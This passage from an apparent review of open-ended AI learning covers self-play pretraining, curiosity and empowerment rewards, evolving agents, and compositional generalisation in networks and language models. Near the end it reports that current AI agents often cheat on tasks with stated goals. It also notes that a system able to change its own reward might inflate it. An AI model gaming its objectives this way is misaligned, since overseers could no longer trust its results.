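All these systems start from a model that has already learned from people. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two small networks with random weights, a generator and a learner. The generator writes programs in a minimal language that can in principle express any computation. A machine runs each program and records its output as a sequence of bytes (whole numbers from 0 to 255). The learner trains to predict each byte from the ones before it. Every string of instructions in this language runs without error, so the system needs no check to reject broken programs.

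The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that are hard to predict. But a program could earn that reward by inserting random bytes, which is the noisy television again. They chose a reward for learning progress:

r = |∇L · P(θ_past − θ_now)|

Here θ_now is the learner's current weights and θ_past is its weights from halfway through training so far. The gradient ∇L measures how the learner's error on the new sequence changes with each weight, and P rescales each weight according to the training algorithm's step size. Without P, the product would approximate how much the learner's error on that sequence has fallen since the halfway point, so the reward is close to the learning-progress formula given earlier.

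Suppose a learner has only two weights and, leaving out P, θ_past − θ_now is (0.3, −0.1). A sequence with a gradient of (2, 0) scores 0.6, because learning it would move the weights further in the direction they have been moving. A noisy sequence might have a gradient of (1, 3), which scores 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. A sequence the learner has mastered has a gradient near zero and scores almost nothing.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on real text, images, speech, melodies, DNA and computer code, none of which it had trained on. Its prediction error fell steadily as they spent more computation C on self-play, and followed the curve

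L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.123 for web text, compared with published values of 0.048 to 0.099 for models trained directly on text. The exponent describes how quickly the error approaches the floor E, and the researchers expect that floor to be higher for a learner that never trains on real data. The larger exponent therefore doesn't mean that the learner predicted text better.

Two comparisons with random programs show what self-play adds. In the first, a learner trained on programs drawn at random from the same language, with shorter ones more likely. Its error fell much more slowly than with self-play, so a space that contains every possible pattern is not enough without a good way to search it. The second comparison looked at which programs each method produced. By round 512, the self-play generator had written programs that output Fibonacci numbers, geometric sequences,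 and quadratic and cubic sequences. A search of 164 million random programs found none of these.

The other comparison was with a learner trained on sequences from hand-designed grammars, which nest patterns inside one another as sentences contain clauses. This learner did better than self-play on text and code, but worse on images, music and other sound. The human design helped on data it suited, while self-play learned patterns that were useful across more kinds of data.

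The self-play learner also showed few-shot adaptation. Given enough examples, it reversed strings almost perfectly and improved at adding numbers. Learners trained on random programs could do little of this, and those trained on the grammars did well on only one of the six tasks, recalling which items went together.

Self-play gave a more modest benefit when the network was then trained on real data. On a set of sound recordings, a network that started from self-play finished learning after 320 million bytes, compared with 496 million for one that started from random weights. The gap in error between them had narrowed considerably by the end, and the comparison doesn't count the self-play itself.

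These models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and nobody yet knows whether the results hold in models large enough to be useful. Cowsik and colleagues also chose settings such as the learning rate using prediction errors on web text and DNA, so real data influenced the training indirectly. They acknowledge that self-play cannot teach a model facts about the world, such as the capital of France.

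### What people still supply

Zhao, Huang, Sick and their colleagues used no human-written questions or answers in their main training loops. Bailey and colleagues kept human-derived problems as targets, and only Cowsik and colleagues trained without any human text. The table shows what people still provided.

| System | Starting model | Space of tasks | Source of correct answers | Rule for useful tasks |
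|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Trained on human text and code | Three kinds of Python puzzle | Python interpreter | Reward for difficulty |
| Huang and colleagues | Trained on human text | Maths questions | Majority vote | Reward for uncertainty, and a filter |
| Sick and colleagues | Trained on human text and instructions | Topics chosen by researchers | The model's own answers, as hints | Two consistency filters |
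| Bailey and colleagues | Trained on human text and formal proofs | Theorems related to human-derived targets | Lean | Difficulty, and a hand-tuned Guide |
| Cowsik and colleagues | Random weights | Programs in a minimal language | The programs' own output | Reward for learning progress |

Human examples can also widen the range of tasks that a model proposes. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several language models for 1,000 tasks each and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples, the most varied set scored 12.0. Prompts that drew on a whole collection of human-written tasks raised the score to 29.1, higher than the collection's own 20.0.

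The same researchers surveyed self-play research and found that most of it concerns subjects such as mathematics and code, where software can check an answer. Stories and scientific hypotheses have no such checker. *J-Zero* (2026) extends the loop to these subjects by training a judge alongside the question-writer and the solver, but the judge relies on an existing set of preferences between pairs of answers. Judges are also easy to mislead. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of answers in which length, formatting or tone could distract from quality. GPT-5.1 picked the better answer 54% of the time on its own and 75% of the time with explicit marking criteria.

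## Can useful behaviour arise without a specified reward?

The language models that wrote their own puzzles still earned a reward for correct answers. Other experiments reward no outside task. Some compute the reward from a general formula, such as one for curiosity, some let agents evolve with no reward, and some let the reward itself change from one generation to the next. Agents in these experiments learn to play games and find food, but few of the studies test them in an unfamiliar environment.

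### Rewards for surprise

Burda and colleagues reward an agent for its prediction error:

r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the current image, aₜ is the action, and φ is a network that condenses an image into a short list of numbers called features. The network f predicts the features of the next image. If it predicts (0.5, 0.5) and the actual features are (0.2, 0.9), the reward is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25.

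"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" tested agents trained with curiosity as their only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The game score was used only for evaluation. The agents also received no signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal the objective. In Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough to produce a high score. With one type of learned features, the curious agents outscored random agents in 75% of the Atari games.

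In Breakout, the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated as the ball removes them, so a curious agent keeps hitting them and collects points. It also has a reason to avoid losing, which would return it to a wall of bricks it can already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often matches the score because game designers arrange their games to lead players onwards. In games where they don't match, a curious agent can do worse than a random one.

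Curious agents can get stuck watching unpredictable noise, a known failure called the noisy television problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measures its effect in a grid where half the cells show a predictable pattern and the other half show 200 random pixels, redrawn at every visit. After 35,000 steps, an agent with the earliest form of curiosity still had an average prediction error of 7.11 on the predictable half. The lowest possible error on the random half is 7.07, so the agent predicted the learnable patterns no better than an ideal predictor could predict the noise.

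### Rewards for novelty

A simpler reward depends on how often the agent has visited a state s. A common formula is

r = 1/√N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. This doesn't work directly with camera images, because the same image rarely appears twice. Some researchers therefore estimate the counts with a statistical model. Others use random network distillation, which *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* describes. One network, g, has random weights that never change. A second network, ĝ, learns to copy its output on the images the agent sees, and the reward is the copying error:

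r = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

The error is small for familiar images and larger for unfamiliar ones. Because the agent doesn't have to predict what happens next, unpredictability alone doesn't add to the reward. A stream of fresh noise can still look new, however.

Novelty rewards fade as things become familiar, so the agent has to learn from a reward that keeps changing. Richard Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, warns that agents may abandon behaviour that helps them survive in favour of something newer. Under the counting formula, a robot's thousandth visit to its charger earns a reward of only 0.03.

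### Rewards for control

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it observes next. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definition, which can be written as

E(s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

where S′ is the next state, A is the action and H is uncertainty in bits. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions in state s. The first term is high when many outcomes are possible, and the second is low when the agent's action determines which one occurs.

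An agent that can move in four directions can reach four different cells from the middle of an empty grid, so its empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave it where it is, so it has three possible outcomes and an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If its motors moved it at random whatever its commands, its empowerment would be zero everywhere.

An agent may need several actions to control something. Suppose it makes two presses, choosing between two buttons each time, and a light comes on if and only if the two presses differ. The two presses together determine the light, but if the agent chooses at random, neither press alone gives any information about it. One-step empowerment therefore misses this control. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) instead uses sequences of K actions,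 which draws the agent towards states from which it can reach the most future states.

Exact empowerment is "notoriously expensive to compute", according to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021). Belikov describes an approximation that trains a network q to guess which action the agent took from the states before and after it:

r = log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)

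If the policy π picks each of four actions a quarter of the time and q always identifies the right one, the reward is 0 − (−2) = 2 bits.

Such an agent can get stuck on anything that has many settings and responds reliably, such as an elaborate switch. Two agents can also reward each other with meaningless messages. If one picks at random from 16 messages and the other has a different fixed reply to each, the sender gets a reward of 4 bits per exchange, though neither agent achieves anything.

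Belikov doubts that changing the agent alone can solve this, and proposes giving it a limited supply of energy. As the energy ran down, the agent's motors would become unreliable, which would lower its empowerment, so it would have to leave the switch to recharge. This is a plan for experiments, and it would depend on people designing the environment more carefully.

### Agents that evolve with no reward

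Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, removed the reward. Their agents live on a grid and need water, energy and "biomass", the material for making offspring. Each agent is controlled by a small neural network that does not change during the agent's life. An agent with enough resources can copy itself, and the simulator makes small random changes to the copy's network. Networks that are good at getting food and water become more common because the agents that have them reproduce more.

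The worlds ranged from 64 × 64 to 1,024 × 1,024 cells, and the largest populations exceeded 60,000. Most runs lasted two million steps unless the population died out first.

One world was a beach with water on one side. Early agents strayed onto land, couldn't find their way back and died there. The total biomass was fixed, so as food built up on land, the population in the water shrank. Some populations recovered when agents evolved to walk inland, eat and return to the water, which the researchers call mining. They recorded mining whenever the loose biomass on land fell at least 10% below its peak.

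The table compares agents that could sense direction with agents that couldn't, with four runs in each condition.

| World size | Starting population | Compass: mined | Compass: died out | No compass: mined | No compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
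| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To test whether a large world succeeds more often simply because it amounts to many small worlds side by side, Bejjani and colleagues compared 4 runs at 512 × 512, 16 at 256 × 256 and 64 at 128 × 128, so that each group had the same total area and starting population. Agents with a compass mined in all of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but much less reliably in the small ones. The researchers suggest that a larger population produces more mutations, and that a successful mutant takes longer to spread across a large world, so more variety survives.

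Sight also helped. In a 512 × 512 ocean, agents that could see the cells around them had an average population of 16,345, compared with 7,323 for blind agents, and they spent more time eating and less time moving. The evidence that they became better hunters is weaker. Sighted agents made about 0.75 kills per attack, against 0.38 for blind agents, but in the 128 × 128 ocean blind agents had the higher rate. An attack hits every agent in a block of nine cells, and blind agents sometimes crowd together, so a high kill rate doesn't necessarily mean good aim.

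In John's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (2026), an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, study leader Aaron Walsman says he wants to find out what agents and environments need for particular behaviours to emerge. He says the work is not meant to produce a new engineering method in the near term.

### Rewards that change between generations

Bailey kept the reward but let it change. He simulated creatures called Ents, which eat plants, reproduce and die. All of them share one neural network, which keeps learning from their combined experience. An Ent's reward at each step is

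R = f·θ_food + b·θ_birth + p·θ_pain + Σ ΔCⱼθⱼ

where f is the food eaten, b the number of offspring, p the pain felt and ΔCⱼ the change in its stock of item j. There are four kinds of item, one of which is coins. Each θ is a weight that determines how much that part counts.

Every Ent inherits its mother's weights, along with the total reward that it should expect from each part by a given age. When it becomes a mother itself, it passes on adjusted weights for everything except pain:

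θᵢ(child) = θᵢ(mother) + βᵢ × sign(Aᵢ − Eᵢ)

Aᵢ is the reward the mother has collected from part i, Eᵢ is the expected amount, and βᵢ is a small step. Suppose the coin weight is 0.30 and the step is 0.01. A mother that has collected less coin reward than expected passes on a weight of 0.29, and one that has collected more passes on 0.31. If coins distract Ents from eating and mating, those with the highest coin weights have fewer young, and the average weight falls.

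Bailey had trained the Ents to collect coins, which were useless. He then raised the supply from 10 coins every ten seconds to 107 or 150 by halfway through the run. The table shows how many populations survived.

| What could change | Slower rise in coins | Faster rise in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Inherited traits, such as body size | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour, through learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
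| Behaviour and inherited traits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and reward weights | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Behaviour, reward weights and inherited traits | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

In populations that survived, the coin weight fell from 0.30 to about 0.03. When Bailey instead made coins supply energy and increase fertility, the weight rose to its maximum of 1 and all 12 populations survived. When coins were mildly poisonous and increased slowly, 9 of 12 populations survived. None of 12 survived a stronger poison that increased faster, so the weights can adapt too slowly to save the population.

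The comparison shows the value of a reward that can be corrected, but the fixed reward was a weak baseline because Bailey had deliberately made it wrong for the new conditions. Even under that reward, Ents would have earned more by collecting fewer coins and living longer, but they died out before they learned this. Bailey didn't compare his method with curiosity or novelty rewards.

A system that can change its own reward might also raise every reward weight just to collect more reward. Bailey found no consistent rise in the weights under stable conditions, perhaps because Ents that spend their time on the wrong things die.

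### Language models with no assigned task

Nachkov and colleagues left an agent to choose its own tasks, and it wrote calculators and prime-number checkers. Its choices depended heavily on its prompt. It explored the files around it only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then often kept rereading the same ones. It proposed the most varied tasks when the prompt told it to record each task with the action and the outcome. Feedback from a user changed its next task, but the effect soon disappeared because the agent did not save the feedback.

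In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran a similar test three times on each of six leading models from that year. Every run had ten cycles, and the model could save notes and send messages to an operator. Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven runs the model carried out projects, in four it ran experiments on itself, and in seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. All six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 were projects, while all three runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were philosophical. Grok 4 produced each pattern once.

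In one project, o3 modified an algorithm based on ants' scent trails so that some trails repel instead of attract. It wrote a simulation to test the idea and found four bugs by reading the code. It could not run the program, so nobody learned whether the idea worked.

Szeider attributes the patterns mainly to training data and model design. He also kept the randomness of word choice at or near zero, which may have made each model's runs more alike. This can't fully explain the similarity, since Grok 4's runs varied even at zero.

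### Objectives built into the world

The evolving grid agents receive no reward, but people wrote the rules for staying alive. Those rules act as a success test, because a network disappears if the agents that have it don't reproduce. They don't specify how to survive, so behaviour that nobody programmed, such as mining, can evolve.

The designers' other choices affect which behaviours help an agent survive. Mining is useful only because the designers put water and land in different places, and it rarely evolved in agents without a compass. On a 256 × 256 beach, starting with more biomass made mining more common and extinction rarer. Halving the damage from an attack made attacks less common. Changing the starting population from 128 to 8,192 made little difference, because the food supply soon brought every population to a similar size.

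Bailey chose the parts of the Ents' reward and their starting weights by hand. His method can change how much coins matter, but it can't add a part that nobody listed. For the language models, the objective is in the prompt. Szeider tells the model "You have no external task and can do what you want", but also describes it as designed for continuous exploration and tells it to choose what to explore. *Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025) likewise proposes "goal-free" societies of agents, but curiosity drives them.

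These systems therefore still have an external objective in the broader sense, even though no one assigned them a task. Much of the specification is in the environment instead of the reward, as with the squirrel in *Reward is enough*. So mining is useful to the agents that do it, but it would be useful to people only if they had built a world in which the agents' survival required something people wanted done.

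### What the experiments measure about adaptation

Burda and colleagues trained agents on the first level of Super Mario Bros. using only curiosity, then continued the training on a new level and compared them with agents trained there from scratch. The earlier training helped a lot on a level with the same daytime colours. On a level set at night, it helped less, and only when the agent used learned features instead of random ones. These results show that skills learned through curiosity can carry over to a new level when training continues there. They do not show that these skills carry over better than skills learned from the game's score, because no agent in this comparison had trained on the score.

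Bailey's experiments also measure adaptation after further training, in this case over many generations. In one, he introduced coins to a population that had never encountered them and had a coin weight close to zero. The Ents continued to ignore useless coins, but when coins were beneficial, the weight rose to its maximum and the Ents gathered where the coins fell. Bailey had included the coin weight in advance, so the Ents didn't have to discover a new kind of reward.

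The studies of language models without tasks contain no comparable test, and neither do the grid-world experiments, in which every population started from random networks. Bejjani and colleagues also evolved separate populations on other terrains. Among agents with a compass, mining appeared in all four runs on an island but in only two of four around a lake, perhaps because walking straight east or west always leads to water on the island. They could test adaptation by moving an evolved beach population to the lake and comparing it with a new one. If the beach agents had merely evolved to walk in one fixed direction to find water, many would probably die.

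## What enables a system to combine known skills in new situations?

Compositional generalisation means solving a new problem by recombining parts that were learned separately. For example, an agent that has evolved to find water by always walking east will fail wherever the water lies to the north, but one that has separately learned to walk in any direction and to recognise where water lies could combine the two skills. This matters for adaptation because training can't cover every combination; just ten skills allow 100,000 possible five-step sequences.

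### A test made of simple commands

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. The test has 20,910 commands, built from 13 words, and each has exactly one correct translation.

Suppose a learner has seen "jump" only on its own, but has seen "twice", "around left" and "after" with other verbs. It can still work out "jump around left after jump twice":

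1. "Jump" means JUMP, so "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP.
2. "Around left" means turning left and then acting, four times over. "Jump around left" is therefore LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.
3. "After" puts the second part first, so the whole command is JUMP JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.

Lake and Baroni tested small recurrent networks, which were then the standard tool for machine translation. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on only 4% of the commands, or about 840 examples, still gave roughly 93% accuracy. But because the split was random, the parts of almost every test command had also appeared in similar combinations during training.

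The networks did far worse when they had to apply a rule to a new word. In one experiment, the training set included every use of "walk", "run" and "look" but only the bare command "jump". The best network translated 1.2% of the longer "jump" commands correctly. The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%, probably because commands such as "walk left" also contain the action of turning left, so that action appeared in many contexts during training. The networks needed many examples to learn to combine "jump" with other words. Adding eight longer "jump" commands to the training set raised the "jump" score to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

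Networks trained on commands that required up to 22 actions also did poorly on commands that required 24 to 48, getting at most 20.8% right, although every word had appeared in training.

These failures bear on an argument that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made in 1988. As Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) explain in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A system that represents the sentence as a relation with three slots can fill the slots in any order, so it doesn't have to learn the second sentence separately. A neural network could store the two sentences in unrelated ways. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be made to handle both, but objected that nothing about networks explains why the two abilities always go together in people.

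### Practising on many small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to answer the challenge by changing how a network trains. They used a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 1.4 million parameters. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), trains it on a stream of short tasks called episodes:

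1. A program invents a small language. Four words each stand for a colour, and three others stand for rules that repeat or rearrange the colours next to them.
2. The program writes 14 study examples in this language, each with its translation, and up to ten new commands.
3. The network receives the study examples together with one of the new commands, and outputs a sequence of colours.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights towards the target sequence.
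5. The next episode uses a different language. The same words now have other meanings, so memorising them doesn't help.

Training repeats this over 100,000 episodes. The weights then stay fixed, so the network has to infer each new language from its study examples alone, which is few-shot adaptation.

In the language that Lake and Baroni held out for testing, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. "Dax fep" is red, red, red, and "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. A learner who understands these rules can translate "wif blicket dax kiki lug" as blue, green, red, green.

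Twenty-five adults learned this language online and answered exactly right 80.7% of the time. The network averaged 82.4% when it sampled answers from its own probabilities. On outputs longer than any in the study examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The network's figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs, in which the network scored 100% when it always gave its most probable answer. The network resembled people partly because Lake and Baroni trained it on typical human errors at about the human rate.

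They also returned to SCAN, this time creating episodes by shuffling the meanings of its words. The table shows the percentage of commands translated correctly.

| SCAN test | Ordinary transformer | Transformer with MLC |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen commands | 100% | 99.98% |
| "Jump" seen only on its own | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| New combination: "around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
| New combination: "opposite right" | 0% | 99.94% |
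| Longer sequences of actions | – | 0% |

Training with shuffled word meanings made the network very good at using new words, but the network failed completely at producing longer outputs, which this training did not give it practice in.

### What people bring to the same task

The adults in the experiment learned each rule from two demonstrations and then saw examples that combined the rules, without ever having practised on thousands of invented languages. Everyone saw the combinations last, so the experiment can't show whether that order helped. The human score may be a little high, because the researchers excluded five of the 30 recruits who failed attention checks and dropped answers from stages in which a participant had not mastered the study examples.

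People did bring their own expectations to the task. Lake and Baroni asked 29 other adults to guess the meaning of seven commands without seeing any examples. Seventeen of them answered with one colour for each word, in the order of the words. The same expectation accounted for about a quarter of the errors in the main experiment, where people sometimes treated a rule word as if it stood for a colour.

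It is less clear where this ability comes from. Lake and Baroni accept that children don't acquire it by working through a long series of related grammars. But they point out that children aren't born able to combine functions as adults do, and that the ability changes considerably between infancy and preschool, which they think could be partly due to practice. If so, children get that practice from ordinary life and, later, from school. In MLC, the network got its practice from a program whose designers had decided how many rules a language has, what the rules can do and how long an answer can be, so external design produced its flexibility.

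### Outside the practised range

Design also limited that flexibility. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that MLC works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, and that it won't by itself prepare a network for other kinds of episodes.

Goodale and Mascarenhas show that the range of new situations a network can handle can be narrow. Rules in the training episodes produced between two and eight colours. The trained network could learn a new word for "repeat three times", but not one for "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". When they retrained the network without any rules of length four, it couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, though it had practised with shorter and longer rules. They expect people would have no trouble with this, but they didn't test any.

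They also found that the network failed on some commands within the range it had practised. They wrote 100 random commands in the test language and tested the network on each one with every assignment of words to colours. It was always right on 51, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one command, its accuracy was 62% when the colour it had to use in a new way was green, and 16% when that colour was yellow. If the network had learned the rule, the choice of colour should not have affected its accuracy.

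Lake and Baroni tested their network on 200 languages that counted as new because no training language had the same set of rules. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) found that 179 of them did match a training language once they ignored which word carried which rule and colour. The network may therefore have remembered familiar sets of rules and only had to match the words to them. That is still adaptation, but a much weaker form than learning rules it had never seen together.

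### Can reinforcement learning teach a model to combine skills?

Language models learn many separate skills from text. Researchers disagree about whether later reinforcement learning adds anything new or only makes a model use what it has already learned more reliably. Combining skills is a good test of this, because an experimenter can make sure that a model knows each skill but has never practised the combination.

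Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied how a model combines skills, using invented functions that change strings of letters. Suppose f reverses a string and g adds an "x" to the end. A model that knows both should work out that g(f("cat")) is "tacx". The researchers first taught a model the individual functions by ordinary next-word training, then used reinforcement learning on simple combinations. The model learned to handle combinations it had not practised, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's individual operations.

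The model's gains in combining functions depended on what it practised. Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on the separate functions made the model very good at each one but did not teach it to combine them. Next-word training on the same combined examples did not produce these gains either.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry in tasks closer to programming. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The researchers trained copies of one model on either single-step or combined tasks, for the same number of training steps. Training on combined tasks helped with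 both kinds, while training on single-step tasks helped little with combined ones.

The gap depended on how the steps fitted together. It was smallest when the model only had to repeat one operation, larger when it had to alternate between inserting and deleting, and largest when it had to work on several branches and then merge the results. On the branching tasks, the accuracy of the model trained on single steps soon fell to almost zero as the problems grew, though the model made hardly any mistakes on the steps themselves. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar pattern in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately nearly always failed on problems that needed both.

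He and colleagues give two reasons why a model that usually gets single steps right can still fail at a long task. First, errors accumulate, so a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. Second, a long task leads to intermediate states that single-step exercises may never include, so the model's accuracy on each step can also fall.

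Practising combinations doesn't always work. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems brought no improvement when the model's earlier training had covered only the separate problems, but it worked well when that training had included some two-part examples. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

The difficulty of the first training problems may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. A model that solves a chain once in 1,000 attempts has only a 0.8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. Yuan and colleagues started with simple combinations, which a model is more likely to get right by luck. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, reinforcement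 learning alone left accuracy below 3%. A warm-up on worked combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. The two stages together took half as much training as reinforcement learning alone.

Two other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can help models find new solutions as well as improve existing ones. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a small transformer that was trained on chains of symbol replacements and then rewarded only for correct final answers. It learned to solve problems that the model before reinforcement learning rarely solved, even with many more attempts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models trained with reinforcement learning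 found solutions with structures that had not appeared in training. But they learned balanced structures, such as (2 + 3) × (5 − 4), before deeply nested ones, and some nested structures stayed unreliable throughout.

The approach also works on ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. After training on these pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 73.7% of three-part problems, compared with 46.4% after the same kind of training on the original problems. Software can make such pairs, but people wrote the problems and the rule for joining them.

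### Primitives, operators and closure

The string functions and list operations came with their parts already labelled. In most environments an agent would have to discover for itself which parts are worth reusing. Momennejad and Raileanu propose a theory of this. Their framework has three elements:

- **Primitives (P)** are the smallest reusable units. Some represent things, such as objects and places, and others are operations, such as comparing two distances or checking an answer.
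- **Operators (C)** are ways of putting primitives together, such as doing one after another, repeating them or choosing between them.
- **The closure, L(P, C)**, is everything that the system can build by applying the operators to the primitives again and again.

Suppose a robot has two primitives, "step" (S) and "turn" (T), and one operator, "then", which joins them in sequence. Each primitive is a program by itself, and joining them in pairs gives four more: SS, ST, TS and TT. There are 2ⁿ programs of length n, and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 of length n or less, so the robot has 2,046 programs of up to ten moves, and the number grows without limit as longer programs are allowed. A robot that had stored only ST and TS, as fixed routines it could not take apart or join together, would have just those two programs.

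Momennejad and Raileanu object that systems such as POET and XLand reuse whole skills, which amounts to saying that they resemble the second robot. This objection is about how the systems work internally, so their scores can't settle it. On its held-out tasks, for example, AdA may have recombined what it knew, or its training tasks may have included something close enough to each one.

An infinite closure is of little use on its own. Most of the robot's 2,046 programs just make it wander aimlessly. Momennejad and Raileanu therefore want the smallest set of primitives and operators that covers the tasks that matter. They suggest training a network to predict the next primitive in a solution, as language models predict the next word, and penalizing it for inventing a special-purpose operation when existing ones would work. An agent that can search a building, pick something up and check that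 it has the right object could then do the same underwater by replacing only the primitive for moving.

The paper proposes this idea without including an experiment, but it cites earlier evidence that such primitives can exist inside a language model. Researchers isolated the internal pattern for an operation, such as finding the nearest city, while a model planned a route. When they added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated task, the model began to carry out the same operation.

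One could test the theory directly by training two networks of equal size on the same solutions, one to predict the next primitive and the other to predict the next word. Each held-out task would require half of one familiar skill and half of another, so no complete skill from training would fit. If the theory is right, the first network should do better on these tasks, and by a wider margin than on tasks that require a complete skill. Switching off one primitive in the first network should also make it fail on all the tasks that use that primitive, without affecting its performance on the others.

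### Tasks assembled from parts

Automatic curricula can also use tasks that have parts. Most of them vary only the environment and keep the task fixed. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, vary both, and write each task as a reward machine. This is a small diagram of states that records how far the agent has got. If the machine is in state u and the agent's surroundings match a set of conditions L, the machine moves to the state

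u′ = δ(u, L)

and pays the reward R(u, u′).

For the instruction "go to a ball, then go to a red square", the machine starts in state u₀. It moves to u₁ when the agent faces a ball, then to the final state when the agent faces a red square. This last transition gives a reward of 1. Facing a red square while the machine is in u₀ has no effect. The reward therefore depends on what the agent has already done, unlike the Markov rewards described earlier. Because each instruction is a chain of simple steps, a program can create new tasks by adding, removing or replacing a step.

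Only 2.7% of the random pairings of task and environment in this study were solvable. For example, a task might require finding a red door in a building that has none. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost nothing. Agents trained with robust PLR or ACCEL did far better, including on 150 problems that the researchers designed by hand. In some of these, the agent had to pick up keys that were not in the instruction, so it had to add a familiar step without being told to.

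Furelos-Blanco and colleagues then built each task only from objects present in its environment, which made 83.4% of the task-environment pairs solvable. With this rule, random sampling did as well as the automatic curricula, scoring about 92% on the hand-designed problems. The curricula had helped mainly by finding solvable pairs, and a single rule written by people achieved the same thing. The study also doesn't measure recombination separately, because its overall scores mix familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problem.

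### Objective, curriculum and architecture

The choice of training tasks has the strongest evidence. In one comparison, He and colleagues changed only the tasks and kept the model, the reward and the number of training steps the same. The SCAN comparison is nearly as well controlled. Both networks were transformers, but the MLC version also received study examples with each command and processed them slightly differently.

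The objective also matters, but the experiments compare two kinds of external objective. Yuan and colleagues found that models generalised better when rewarded for correct final answers than when trained to imitate worked examples. He and colleagues found the same, and saw imitation break down on problems larger than those in training. In both cases, people had decided in advance what counted as a correct answer, and the models still learned to recombine their skills.

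Much less is known about architecture. Changing the training was enough to take a standard transformer from getting almost no "jump" commands right to getting nearly all of them right, so that kind of composition doesn't require a special design. Longer outputs or unfamiliar rules might still require one, since the same network failed on them. Nobody has compared a network designed around primitives with an ordinary one on the same combined tasks.

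In nearly all these studies, people also decided that the learner should practise combinations. A system that sets its own tasks might do this without being told to. OMNI-EPIC did so once, when it combined two kinds of bridge, but it trained separate specialists, so its results can't show whether practising such combinations would make a single agent better at the next one.

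## Does a fixed objective make a system safer?

In most of the experiments on combining skills, people decided in advance what counted as a correct answer. A fixed success test might be worth keeping for safety even if it makes the system less adaptable, because people can check the system against it. Knowing the objective helps people predict what result a capable system will reach, but it helps much less in predicting how the system will get there. Current AI agents often cheat on tasks with plainly stated goals.

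### Creativity against control

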